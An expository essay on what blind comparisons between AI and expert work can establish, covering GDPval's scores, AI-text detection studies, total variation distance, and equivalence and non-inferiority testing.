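# What Follows When Experts Cannot Tell AI Output from Expert Output

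## Blind comparisons of AI and expert work

A blind comparison is a test in which raters judge AI and human work without knowing which is which. Researchers use it for work that has no answer key, such as a legal memo or a staff manual. People in the relevant trade judge the work against what a competent colleague would have handed in. AI systems now do well in such tests, and people have drawn large conclusions from that.

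In September 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GDPval, a big test of this kind for office work. In one of its tasks, the worker is a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where new and prospective members can live on the property while they buy or build a home there, under a secondary membership called the hale club. The worker has to write the procedure for booking those stays, using one file with the booking steps and another with screenshots. The result must be a PDF that is easy to follow, looks professionally branded and works both in print and on a screen, because the whole concierge team will use it as the official reference. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* reproduces the request and shows two attempts, one by a human professional and one by GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model.

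A grader from the same occupation gets the request, the two files and both PDFs, with no names on them. The grader picks the better PDF or calls a tie, and writes down why. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the result as a win, tie or loss for the model against the human baseline. That baseline is the task writer's own work, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*. This probably favors the human side a little, since the task writer knows what they had in mind.

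Researchers can ask graders two questions. The source question asks which item a machine made. The quality question, the only one GDPval's graders answered, asks which item is better, or whether each is acceptable. The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the imitation game, is a source question in the form of a conversation. Because a source question has a right answer, a grader who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average when shown one AI item and one human item, and 25% of the time when picking the single human item out of four. The quality question has no right answer, so researchers compare the results with parity, where the AI's work wins as often as it loses.

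### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors, order clerks and private detectives. They were chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, as the occupations in each sector that earn the most in total and that people do mostly on a computer. Professionals with at least four years in the job, and 14 on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own past work. An average task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts reviewed each task about five times before it was included.

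The win rates come from a smaller set of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. The team had each model attempt every task three times and gave each attempt to three graders, for nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, far longer than a quick vote between two chatbot answers, so experts spent about 2,000 hours grading each model.

The graders often disagreed with one another. For each pair of graders who judged the same item, Patwardhan and colleagues scored agreement as 1 if the verdicts matched, 0 if they were opposite, and 0.5 if only one grader called a tie. The average was 71%. Two graders who flipped coins and never called a tie would average 50%, so the experts' agreement was closer to 50% than to 100%. They agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

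The tasks are narrower than the jobs. The team left out work that depends on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. Each request also gives the full context up front and the model answers once, whereas an actual concierge might spend the first morning finding out what the manager wants.

### The scores so far

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was the best model in the first results. Graders rated its work better than the human's or as good in 47.6% of comparisons, and preferred the human's work in the rest. The 2025 paper described the 47.6% as "just over half" of the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues corrected this to "just under half" in the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

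That result is out of date. Patwardhan and colleagues later reported on their ICLR poster that several models were above 50% and that the top one had reached roughly 74% wins and ties. They do not name the top model in the text, but the number fits GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 74.1% in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). OpenAI attributes that announcement's headline figure, 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, to "expert human judges". In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 84.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3%, without stating who or what did the grading. The December 2025 scores for GPT-5.2 are therefore safer evidence of what human experts think.

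| Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | – | – | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | – | – | 15.1% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two by subtraction. They are useful because a "wins or ties" score counts every tie in the model's favor. If graders call a tie in a share *t* of comparisons and split the rest evenly, the model scores (1 + *t*)/2, so the 50% line on the poster marks parity only if graders never call a tie. At GPT-5.2 Thinking's tie rate, parity would be about 60.6%, which the model still exceeds. Epoch AI's default chart takes the opposite approach and shows wins alone, so ties don't raise the model's score.

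A win rate also counts every loss the same, whether the model's version was slightly duller than the human's or would have done serious harm.

Public human-graded scores have not kept up with newer models. OpenAI published no GDPval result when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's test scores. But the company still uses the benchmark. Its economists compared, department by department, GPT-5.6's gains on GDPval with the growth in business customers' use of OpenAI's strongest models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. The score therefore seems to track something that customers notice, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 12% of the variation between departments.

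A newer ranking with a similar name, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, also uses OpenAI's tasks and blind comparisons, but it ranks models against each other. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. The scale is anchored by setting another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, which on the usual Elo formula means that it should beat the DeepSeek model about 82 times in 100. These ratings don't show how either model would compare with a human expert. A model could climb the ranking while every model on it was still below the human standard, or after all of them had passed it.

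### Three findings that people confuse

GDPval's results often turn up as evidence that experts "can't tell the difference". The study did not test that. Patwardhan and colleagues write that they kept the comparisons as blind as they could, and removed model names from the filenames, but left style and content alone. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes. Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, occasionally called itself Grok. Experts "may still have been able to infer model origins", the authors concede. Some of the clues were not even stylistic. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated contained stray black squares, which a grader would learn to recognize after seeing two or three. (A prompt that made the model check its own layouts got rid of the squares, and raised its win rate by five percentage points.)

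GDPval therefore measures quality rather than whether raters can identify the source. Outputs are "indistinguishable" when particular raters, on particular tasks and over a particular number of examples, do no better than chance at identifying which ones a machine made. It is a separate finding that raters score the two kinds of work as equal, and another that they prefer the AI's work. Any one of these three findings can hold while the other two fail, as the golf club manual shows.

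Suppose Grok writes a manual exactly as good as the human's but states on page two that it is the author. Every grader rates the two manuals as equally good but knows which one Grok wrote.

Suppose the two manuals share a template and a tone, but the AI's manual leaves out a booking step. Graders prefer the human's version, but their guesses about the source are right only about 50% of the time, because tired concierges skip steps too. Someone who saw only the results of the source question would misjudge the quality of the AI's manual.

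When graders prefer the AI's work, their accuracy in identifying its source can depend on whether they expect the AI or the human to do better. Graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60.0% of comparisons, preferred the human's in 25.9% and called a tie in the rest. Suppose the same graders also had to guess which item came from the AI, and could judge only by quality. If they all assumed that the better item was the AI's, and flipped a coin on ties, they would be right about 67% of the time. The AI's work would then be recognizable because it was better. If they all assumed that the better item was the human's, they would be right only 33% of the time. If half the graders held each view, the group would score 50%, the same as if they could not tell the two apart.

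That last case is a problem for treating the source question as the stricter test. The graders can see a difference in most pairs but don't know which side of it indicates AI, and a few rounds of feedback would teach them. Graders can therefore score at chance either because the work really is alike or because they have the wrong idea of what AI output looks like.

AI and expert work can be rated equal overall because graders see little difference between the items in each pair, or because the AI wins half the pairs and loses the other half. The early GDPval results were much closer to the second pattern, as graders called a tie in only 3.3% of GPT-5's comparisons. Headlines about models "approaching parity" can therefore mislead by suggesting that the paired items were nearly identical, when the experts almost always thought one was better. The models also differed in their strengths, with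 Claude Opus 4.1 doing best on layout and visual polish and GPT-5 doing better at following instructions.

### Three conclusions that people draw

People draw conclusions about ability, training and replacement from all three findings, often without much care about which one the test established.

The argument that the system has expert ability rests on three premises. The first is that experts in an occupation are best placed to notice when someone lacks its skills. The second is that these experts compared the system's work with a professional's on realistic tasks and found it as good or could not tell the two apart. The third is that anything that can repeatedly produce such work must have the skills it requires. OpenAI reasons in roughly this way when it calls GPT-5.2 Thinking its "first model that performs at or above a human expert level". Tejal Patwardhan, GDPval's first author, told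 Axios in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) that the benchmark was "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

The argument about training has two versions. In the first, developers pay experts to write examples for models to learn from, and if experts rate a system's work as equal to their own, the system can write the examples instead. In the second, experts compare pieces of work and record which is better, and a developer trains a second model, called a reward model, on those records to predict what experts would prefer. The reward model can score far more outputs than any panel could read, and the developer trains the original system to raise its scores. Patwardhan and colleagues built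 something similar, an automated grader, but they used it to reduce the cost of evaluation. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

The argument for replacing experts adds a premise about price. If the people who know the work best rate the system's version as equal to a professional's, an employer who switches loses no quality. The system is also much faster and cheaper, so the employer should give it the work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking produced its GDPval work at more than 11 times the speed of the experts and for less than 1% of the cost. OpenAI itself makes the weaker claim that the model can help with professional work "when paired with human oversight". The argument for replacement treats that oversight as unnecessary, on the grounds that a reviewer who cannot tell the system's work from a colleague's has nothing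 to add.

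## Indistinguishable to which judge, and over how many examples

Anyone who claims that two kinds of work are indistinguishable has to specify the judges, the tasks, the number of examples and what the judges could see. Otherwise, the claim could be true of a grader who glances at one PDF and false of a client who receives a hundred. What the judges could see matters because some get only the finished work, while others can also read the reasoning behind it or question whoever produced it.

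### Same articles, different judges

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, showed 60 nonfiction articles to nine freelancers. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same headlines. Four of the freelancers rarely or never wrote with language models, and they identified the source correctly about 52% of the time. The five who often did were right about 95% of the time, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were wrong. The majority vote of those five was correct for all 60 articles. Four more batches included articles from other models and articles reworded to escape detection, and across all 300 articles the majority vote was wrong once.

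The weaker judges mostly had the wrong idea of what AI writing looks like. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to have better grammar, though people make more mistakes. Their confidence was also high, averaging 4.03 out of 5. The frequent users knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Only one of them noticed the recurring names, though 63% of GPT-4o's articles included an Emily or a Sarah.

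Russell and colleagues used a small group of five judges, finding one excellent judge and then hiring four others with similar habits. All four did well on the first batch, which suggests that the original judge wasn't just lucky. Skill at spotting AI text can also go out of date. One of the five caught 93% of GPT-4o's paraphrased articles but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, because it used contractions and slang that this judge associated with people. When the team gave o1-Pro a guide to the clues the judges used and asked it to avoid them, the same judge caught none of its 30 articles, while the other four still caught at least 87%.

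Knowing a subject is a different skill from recognizing how AI writes about it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists several studies in which specialists did little or no better than chance. They include spine surgeons reading fellowship applications and running coaches reading training plans, though those panels had only eight and six people. In a larger study, 63 university lecturers showed some ability, correctly identifying 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

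*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) concludes from 2,318 judgments of news texts that humans "cannot". That conclusion is too broad. In the paper's own data, people more familiar with fake news did better, and the gap between judges can be large, as Russell and colleagues found with their freelancers.

The judge can also be another AI system. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Russell's, gave the same 860 documents to 72 models released since July 2024 (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, 2026). GPT-4o was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. On a much larger set, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. The models may have seen some of these documents in training, but on 200 newer stories their accuracy was at most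 3.4% lower. A finding of indistinguishability can therefore be overturned when a better judge examines the same outputs.

### The best possible judge

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two sources differ, regardless of who is judging. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one event. It ranges from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when no output could come from both.

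Suppose that golf club manuals differ only in how they open:

| The manual opens with | Human manuals | AI manuals | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A welcome to the club | 60% | 40% | Human |
| A statement of purpose | 30% | 30% | Either |
| The first booking step | 10% | 30% | AI |

The largest gap for any event is 20 percentage points, so TV is 0.2. A judge who knows this table and sees equal numbers of human and AI manuals does best by always naming the more likely source. That judge is right 60% of the time (half of 60%, plus half of 30%, plus half of 30%).

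The same reasoning works for any two sources. For each possible output, the best judge picks the source with the larger probability. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Each source's probabilities add up to 1, so the half-sums add up to 1 across all outputs, and the half-gaps add up to TV. The larger probabilities therefore total 1 + TV. Since each source supplies half the items, the best judge is right with probability

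(1 + TV)/2.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the corresponding minimum error, (1 − TV)/2, and stresses that no method can beat it on the same evidence. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies the limit to AI detectors. When TV is below 0.2, even the best possible detector has less than a 70% chance of giving a random AI text a higher AI score than a random human text. The paper also estimated that TV was shrinking as models improved and predicted that detection would get harder. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that, so far, the judges have improved faster.

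By the same formula, if any judge is right a share *a* of the time, TV must be at least 2*a* − 1. Russell and colleagues' frequent users were right 95% of the time, which puts TV for GPT-4o's articles at around 0.9 or more, allowing for some luck in a batch of 60. A judge who scores 50% shows only that TV is at least zero, which is always true. A low score doesn't show that TV is low, since the freelancers who scored 52% were reading those same articles.

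TV also requires two definite sources, and "human writing" isn't one. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. Another team built detectors for essays from a single graduate admissions test and reported near-perfect results, with no sign of bias against non-native writers. Schnell thinks both results could be right, since they concern different writers, tasks and detectors. Likewise, a comparison with one concierge's manual provides little evidence about other concierges' manuals.

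### What happens over many examples

In a test of 40 items, a judge who is right 53% of the time on each item, equally for human and AI work, would look much like someone flipping a coin. But the judge might instead have many items that all came from one source, as when a client wonders whether a contractor has been using AI for everything. The judge can then guess on each item and go with the majority.

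| Items from the same source | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 400 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

As the number of items grows, the judge's edge grows faster than the variation from luck. Over 100 items, the judge averages 53 correct guesses, three more than half, and luck typically moves the count by about five. Over 1,000 items, the judge averages 530, which is 30 more than half, and luck typically moves the count by only about 16.

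Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2024), in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration*, give the number of flips needed to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads slightly more often. If the bias is ε, it takes on the order of 1/ε² flips, so halving the bias quadruples the number. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) makes the same point about text, showing that if two sources differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between large enough samples from each gets close to 1. The claim that nobody can tell AI output from expert output is therefore much weaker when it covers one memo than when it covers a year of memos.

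The arithmetic assumes that each guess is independent of the others. A thousand near-copies of one memo would give the judge little more information than the first. The same assumption can make an experiment's evidence look stronger than it is. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned roughly half of them that a detector would scan the result. Other people then compared pairs of pieces, one from each group, and picked the warned writer's piece as the human one in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons. If they were guessing, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.0002, according to Tabach's test. But the test treats the 1,999 comparisons as independent, when they all reuse the work of 21 writers. One or two unusually human-sounding pieces could account for much of the result.

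### Every judge, or only the ones in the room

Cryptographers needed a version of indistinguishability that would hold against unknown judges. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, considered every adversary with "polynomially bounded" resources, whose computing grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They proved, assuming a certain mathematical problem is hard, that such an adversary would find it hard to extract any information about a message from its encrypted form. For example, such an adversary who knows that the message is either "yes" or "no" still can't do noticeably better than guess. Andrew Yao gave another definition of security in the same period, which Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, compared with two by Goldwasser and Micali. Yao also applied the idea to pseudorandom generators,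 which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient procedure can tell from a truly random one.

Two sources can be very different even when no feasible judge can tell them apart. A pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 random bits into a million can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and true randomness is almost exactly 1. A judge with unlimited time could list every string the generator can produce and would almost never be wrong, but no real computer could finish the list. The failure of a few dozen experts to tell AI work from human work therefore can't show that the two are alike.

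Cryptographic indistinguishability also holds much better over repeated samples. A judge's advantage is the difference between how often it says "AI" about AI items and about human ones. Marcussen and colleagues describe an argument by Goldwasser and Micali that if no efficient judge has an advantage above δ on one sample, none has an advantage above *k*δ on *k* samples. Cryptographers make δ so small that even a billion samples don't help. For a judge who is right 53% of the time on both kinds of item, δ is 0.06, so at 17 items the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, and no longer guarantees anything.

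Goldreich and Sudan (1998) proved that some pairs of sources look alike to every efficient judge who has *k* samples, but not to one who has *k* + 1. These pairs are mathematical constructions, and at least one source in each can't be efficient to run, according to the paper's abstract. Still, they show that adding more judges is no substitute for adding more examples.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a theory of what the judge may see. In its example, a medical board audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive five years. The board gets two sets of patient files, each file with an outcome attached. In one set the outcomes are real. In the other, each outcome is drawn at random using the probability the program gave that patient. The program passes if no judge in a chosen class says "real" noticeably more often about one set than the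 other.

Dwork and colleagues then give the board more and more access:

- The board sees only the files and outcomes.
- The board also sees the program's prediction for each patient.
- The board can ask the program about patients of its own choosing, such as one who differs from a real patient in a single respect.
- The board can read the program's code.

A program can pass the board's basic test and still give every patient the wrong probability. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient method can distinguish the two groups. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival then passes. Dwork and colleagues also show that letting auditors query a program can make much stronger tests possible with the same computing power, and they argue that auditors of risk scores used in courts should have at least that access.

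GDPval's graders had about as little access as the board at the top of this list. They could read the finished work but couldn't ask either author to redo the manual for a club with different rules. Schnell notes that Turing's interrogator could ask follow-up questions, and that having this option never makes the best possible test less informative.

### Sixty-seven judges of exam problems

For an experiment reported in *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) collected game-theory problems from advanced undergraduate courses at five American universities and had GPT-5 write others. GPT-5 wrote some from a short prompt of the kind a busy professor might use, and others from a 277-line prompt that warned the model that an expert would try to catch it. Gemini 3.0 Pro rewrote every problem in a uniform style, so that the wording wouldn't reveal the source, and wrote a solution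 to each. The team kept 90 problems from the courses and 90 from each prompt.

The judges were 35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates who had taken a game-theory course. Each classified 40 problems as human or AI and earned 50 cents per correct answer. Nineteen judges saw short-prompt problems with solutions, 25 saw long-prompt problems with solutions, and 23 saw long-prompt problems without solutions.

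The 67 judges were right 50.9% of the time on average. Their scores ranged from 30% to 70%, roughly the spread expected if they had all flipped coins. PhD students did no better than undergraduates, and judges' predictions of their own scores were unrelated to their actual scores. They judged 55% of the AI-written problems to be human-written.

Golub and colleagues then ran a pooled test, which combines many raters' judgments to check whether two sets of outputs differ at all. They kept all 2,680 guesses, shuffled the true labels 10,000 times, and counted how often the guesses matched the shuffled labels at least as well as they matched the real ones. That happened less than 2% of the time (*p* = 0.014). They concluded that the AI problems are indistinguishable to any single judge but differ in aggregate.

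Golub and colleagues traced the difference to the solutions. Judges who saw them were 51.2% accurate, and the *p*-value fell to 0.002. Counting only the guesses those judges made with medium or high confidence raised accuracy to 53.4% and lowered *p* to 0.0006, though the paper's conclusion gives this *p*-value as 0.012. Judges who didn't see solutions were 50.3% accurate, with no sign of a difference.

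A pool of 2,680 guesses can reveal a small effect that 40 can't, but Golub and colleagues argue that sample size can't fully explain the contrast between the group and individual judges. When solutions were shown, dropping the low-confidence guesses strengthened the result, even though it removed a large part of the data. A sample of similar size without solutions showed no effect. They think what matters is where the information enters, although they accept that no single judge gets enough of it to beat chance.

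The reply depends on *p*-values that are probably too small. If half the shuffled labels were human, the guesses should match them 50% of the time on average, but the reported average is 48.8%. The shuffles probably had too few human labels. Counting versions with and without solutions separately, the study had 180 human problems and 270 AI ones, although the judges saw about equal numbers of each. The judges said "human" 56% of the time. If only 40% of the shuffled labels were human, as in that set of problems, the guesses would match 0.56 × 0.4 + 0.44 × 0.6 = 48.8% of the time. Against a 50% baseline, the main result has a *p*-value of about 0.18, so chance could easily explain it.

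The results for the separate groups also cast doubt on the combined *p*-value of 0.002. With solutions, the long-prompt group had a *p*-value of 0.105 and the short-prompt group 0.488, and two results that weak shouldn't combine to give such a low value. The 53.4% for confident guesses is stronger evidence, with a *p*-value of roughly 0.02 against a 50% baseline, but it is the best of several subgroups. The gap between 51.2% with solutions and 50.3% without them could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the judges noticed anything, or that solutions helped them.

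There is much better evidence that the problems differ. Golub and colleagues measured nine simple features of each problem and its solution, such as word counts and the number of equations, and fitted a statistical model to predict the source. On problems not used in the fitting, it was right 70% of the time for the long prompt and 67% for the short one. By the best-judge formula, 70% implies a TV of about 0.4 or more, subject to sampling error in a sample of 180. Most of the judges missed this difference, even though it was present in the files they read. However, the model had a big advantage because it was fitted to problems labeled with their source, while the judges got no feedback as they worked.

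The most consistent clue was the length of the solution relative to the problem. The professors' problems had 2.27 words of solution for every word of problem, compared with 1.96 for GPT-5's problems from the short prompt and 1.66 for those from the long one. The professors' problems required more reasoning with less setup. The long prompt, which was about evading detection, instead moved GPT-5's problems further from the professors' on this measure. Golub and colleagues warn that their model learned clues specific to these two prompts, and that a better prompt could probably remove them.

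Golub and colleagues also point out that being different doesn't make the AI problems worse. They worry about a professor who is short of time, generates a whole course's problem sets and finds nothing wrong with any of them. Students wouldn't notice anything odd either, but over a term they would practice on problems that require less reasoning per line than those given to earlier classes. Golub and colleagues leave open whether those students would end up worse at game theory.

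## Failing to find a difference and showing equivalence

Suppose a concierge reads 20 booking manuals, half of them written by an AI system, and correctly names the source of ten. Guessing would get the same score on average, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 30% to 70%. A judge who is right 70% of the time is a useful detector, so this result doesn't show that concierges can't tell the two apart.

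The usual significance test doesn't help. Researchers calculate a *p*-value, the probability of a score at least this far from 50% if the judge were guessing, and call the result significant if it is below 0.05. With 20 manuals, the judge must get at least 15 right, or five or fewer if they read the clues backwards. A concierge with a true accuracy of 70% gets at least 15 right about 42% of the time, so the test would miss this fairly good judge more often than not. The 42% is the test's statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists.

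Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional *p*-value can only be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. Scientists have long known this but still write "no difference" when they mean "no significant difference". *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, a primer on the problem, suggests that one reason may be a need to show that an effect is negligible, which the standard test can't do.

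### Small panels

In *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements* (2025), Menon, Solomon and colleagues gave ten application essays to four ear, nose and throat doctors and four attorneys. ChatGPT wrote five of the essays, and doctors applying for specialist training wrote the other five in 2019. Average ratings differed by about 0.1 on a five-point scale, and none of the differences was significant. The team estimated its power to detect a medium-sized difference at 14.1%, so about six in seven such studies would miss one. They acknowledge that the study was underpowered, but still conclude that the essays are "comparable in quality and perceived authenticity".

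The reviewers judged the essays' quality by scoring readability, originality, persuasiveness and whether they would like to interview the writer. The paper doesn't report how accurately they could tell ChatGPT essays from human ones. A commercial detector did distinguish them, flagging at least 82% of the text in every ChatGPT essay and at most 20% in any human one.

Menon and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Patel and colleagues. Ten plastic surgery residents and faculty rated AI and human essays, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Yet they would have interviewed 58% of the AI-generated applicants and 78% of the real ones, a gap that would matter a great deal to an applicant.

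A study can collect many judgments in total but few for one of the groups it compares. *Can Humans Tell?* found no significant difference (*p* = 0.38), but about 98% of its texts were machine-written. If each text was judged equally often, only around 46 of its 2,318 judgments concerned human writing, and the 95% interval for the difference, which the paper does not report, would extend about 0.3 standard deviations either side of the estimate.

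### Thirty studies of human detection

Mark Ramos's April 2026 review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, covers 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. They yield 34 estimates of how often people identify AI content correctly. Eight of the estimates have 95% intervals wholly above 50%, one has an interval wholly below 50%, and the other 25 have intervals that include 50%. Ramos judged the studies too different to pool and concluded that people in general don't do reliably better than chance.

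The intervals use the number of raters as the sample size, as though each person had made a single judgment. Ramos had little choice, because most studies published only the overall share of correct answers, and counting every judgment as independent would have made the intervals too narrow. But the method makes it almost impossible for a small panel to beat chance, and seven of the panels had between two and eight people, most of them specialists. Eight raters would need to be right about 85% of the time, and three couldn't beat chance even with a perfect score. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy program identified AI statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet their interval includes 50%. The interval for five medical readers who correctly judged 78% of spine MRI reports also includes 50%.

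The review is good evidence that nobody should rely on an untrained reader to catch AI text. Across the studies of application essays and academic writing, average accuracy weighted by sample size was 58%, which is poor for a detector. The review is much weaker evidence that people are guessing. If everyone were guessing, about one of the 34 intervals should have been wholly above 50% by chance, but eight were. The kind of content also seems to matter, since all three estimates for voices were above chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. Ramos screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results, so the review may have missed relevant studies.

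### Testing for equivalence

To show that two things are close enough, researchers set a margin, the largest difference they would accept as negligible, and then try to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that big. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST). One test tries to rule out a true value at or below the bottom of the acceptable range, and the other a true value at or above the top. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval fits inside the range. The concierge's 90% interval, about 33% to 67%, is much too wide to fit inside an acceptable range of 45% to 55%.

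How many judgments would be enough? Suppose the judges really are guessing, and the researchers only want to rule out a true accuracy of 55%. The upper limit of the interval is 1.645 standard errors above the observed score. For an 80% chance that luck leaves the score low enough, they need another 0.84 standard errors of room, so the five-point gap has to equal about 2.49 standard errors. With *n* independent judgments, one standard error is 50/√*n* percentage points. That gives

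*n* = (2.49 × 50 / 5)² ≈ 620.

| Accuracy to rule out | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 155 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 53% | 1,700 |
| 51% | 15,500 |

Ruling out an accuracy of 45% as well, with the same 80% chance of success, raises the required number of judgments from 620 to about 860. If the judges' true accuracy is 52% rather than 50%, the gap to 55% is three points and the study needs about 1,700 judgments.

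Real studies need even more judgments, because raters and items recur. Some raters are better than others, so a rater who answers correctly once is a little more likely to do so again. If each rater makes *m* judgments, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05, 620 becomes about 1,200. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model all come from 220 tasks. An interval around a 50% score would extend 2.2 points either way if the comparisons were independent, and 6.6 points if all nine comparisons for a task always came out the same, so the actual figure is somewhere in between.

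In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) swapped a language model in for each member of a group of human annotators in turn. They then ran an equivalence test on whether the group's level of agreement stayed within a margin. In this test, a small *p*-value is evidence of similarity. The test established equivalence for film ratings (*p* = 0.004) but not for ratings of political claims (*p* = 0.155). The second result leaves open whether the model differs from people on political claims, just as failing to find a difference would. He, Leng and colleagues come close to reading it as evidence that the model does differ.

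Halsey also recommends Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. How informative they are depends on which hypotheses are compared. The concierge's score of ten correct answers out of 20 is 3.7 times as probable under guessing as under the hypothesis that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. It is only about 1.1 times as probable under guessing as under the more realistic hypothesis that accuracy is between 50% and 60%.

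### Who sets the margin

Drug regulators have the most experience with margins. A company whose new drug is cheaper or gentler than the old one may only want to show that it isn't much less effective. This is called a non-inferiority comparison, and the largest acceptable shortfall is the non-inferiority margin. Such comparisons also suit AI systems, since an employer wouldn't object if the AI's work were better than the expert's. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference should lie above the margin.

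The agency wants researchers to set the margin before the trial and justify it by what the loss would mean for patients. It recommends consulting specialists or patient representatives, especially where evidence is limited. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a loss that matters, the researchers should say so rather than choose "an arbitrary achievable margin". They also can't widen the margin on the expectation that the new drug will be more convenient. They have to demonstrate that advantage separately.

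The same rules would make sense for AI. A developer would like a wide margin. The system's low price is a reason to buy it, but not a reason to say its work is as good as an expert's. Graders know the craft, but the clients who will act on a memo suffer the consequences if it is bad, so the clients should have the largest say in how much worse is acceptable.

A non-inferiority margin that looks small can allow a large difference. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography system with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms, using a 5% margin. The human readers wrongly flagged about 48 of every 1,000 women without cancer. A shortfall of five percentage points would have raised that to 98, about twice as many. The system wrongly flagged 57 and found more of the cancers than the human readers did.

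A margin can also be so wide that a useless system passes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalyzed GPT-4's predictions of the results of 70 survey experiments. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, GPT-4's predicted effect was equivalent to the human one in 58 of 156 comparisons. In 42 of those, a prediction of no effect would also have passed, because the human effects were small relative to the margin. The evidence for GPT-4 comes from the other 16, since a model that ignored the experimental treatment would have been expected to pass only one or two of them. Shao and colleagues recommend checking, before running the AI, whether a prediction of no effect would pass against the human data.

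Researchers can measure the quality of exam questions without asking raters, because a good question separates stronger students from weaker ones. Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, write ten-question tests for 71 college classes. Another 20 classes, all in statistics, got questions that human experts had written for a standardized exam. All 1,686 students also took the same pretest, which put them on one scale of ability. The AI's questions scored 0.09 higher than the experts' on how well they separated students, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.25. They were also much easier. Students got 60% of them right, compared with 39% of the experts' questions, and the gap in difficulty was 0.79 standard deviations of student ability (0.65 to 0.94).

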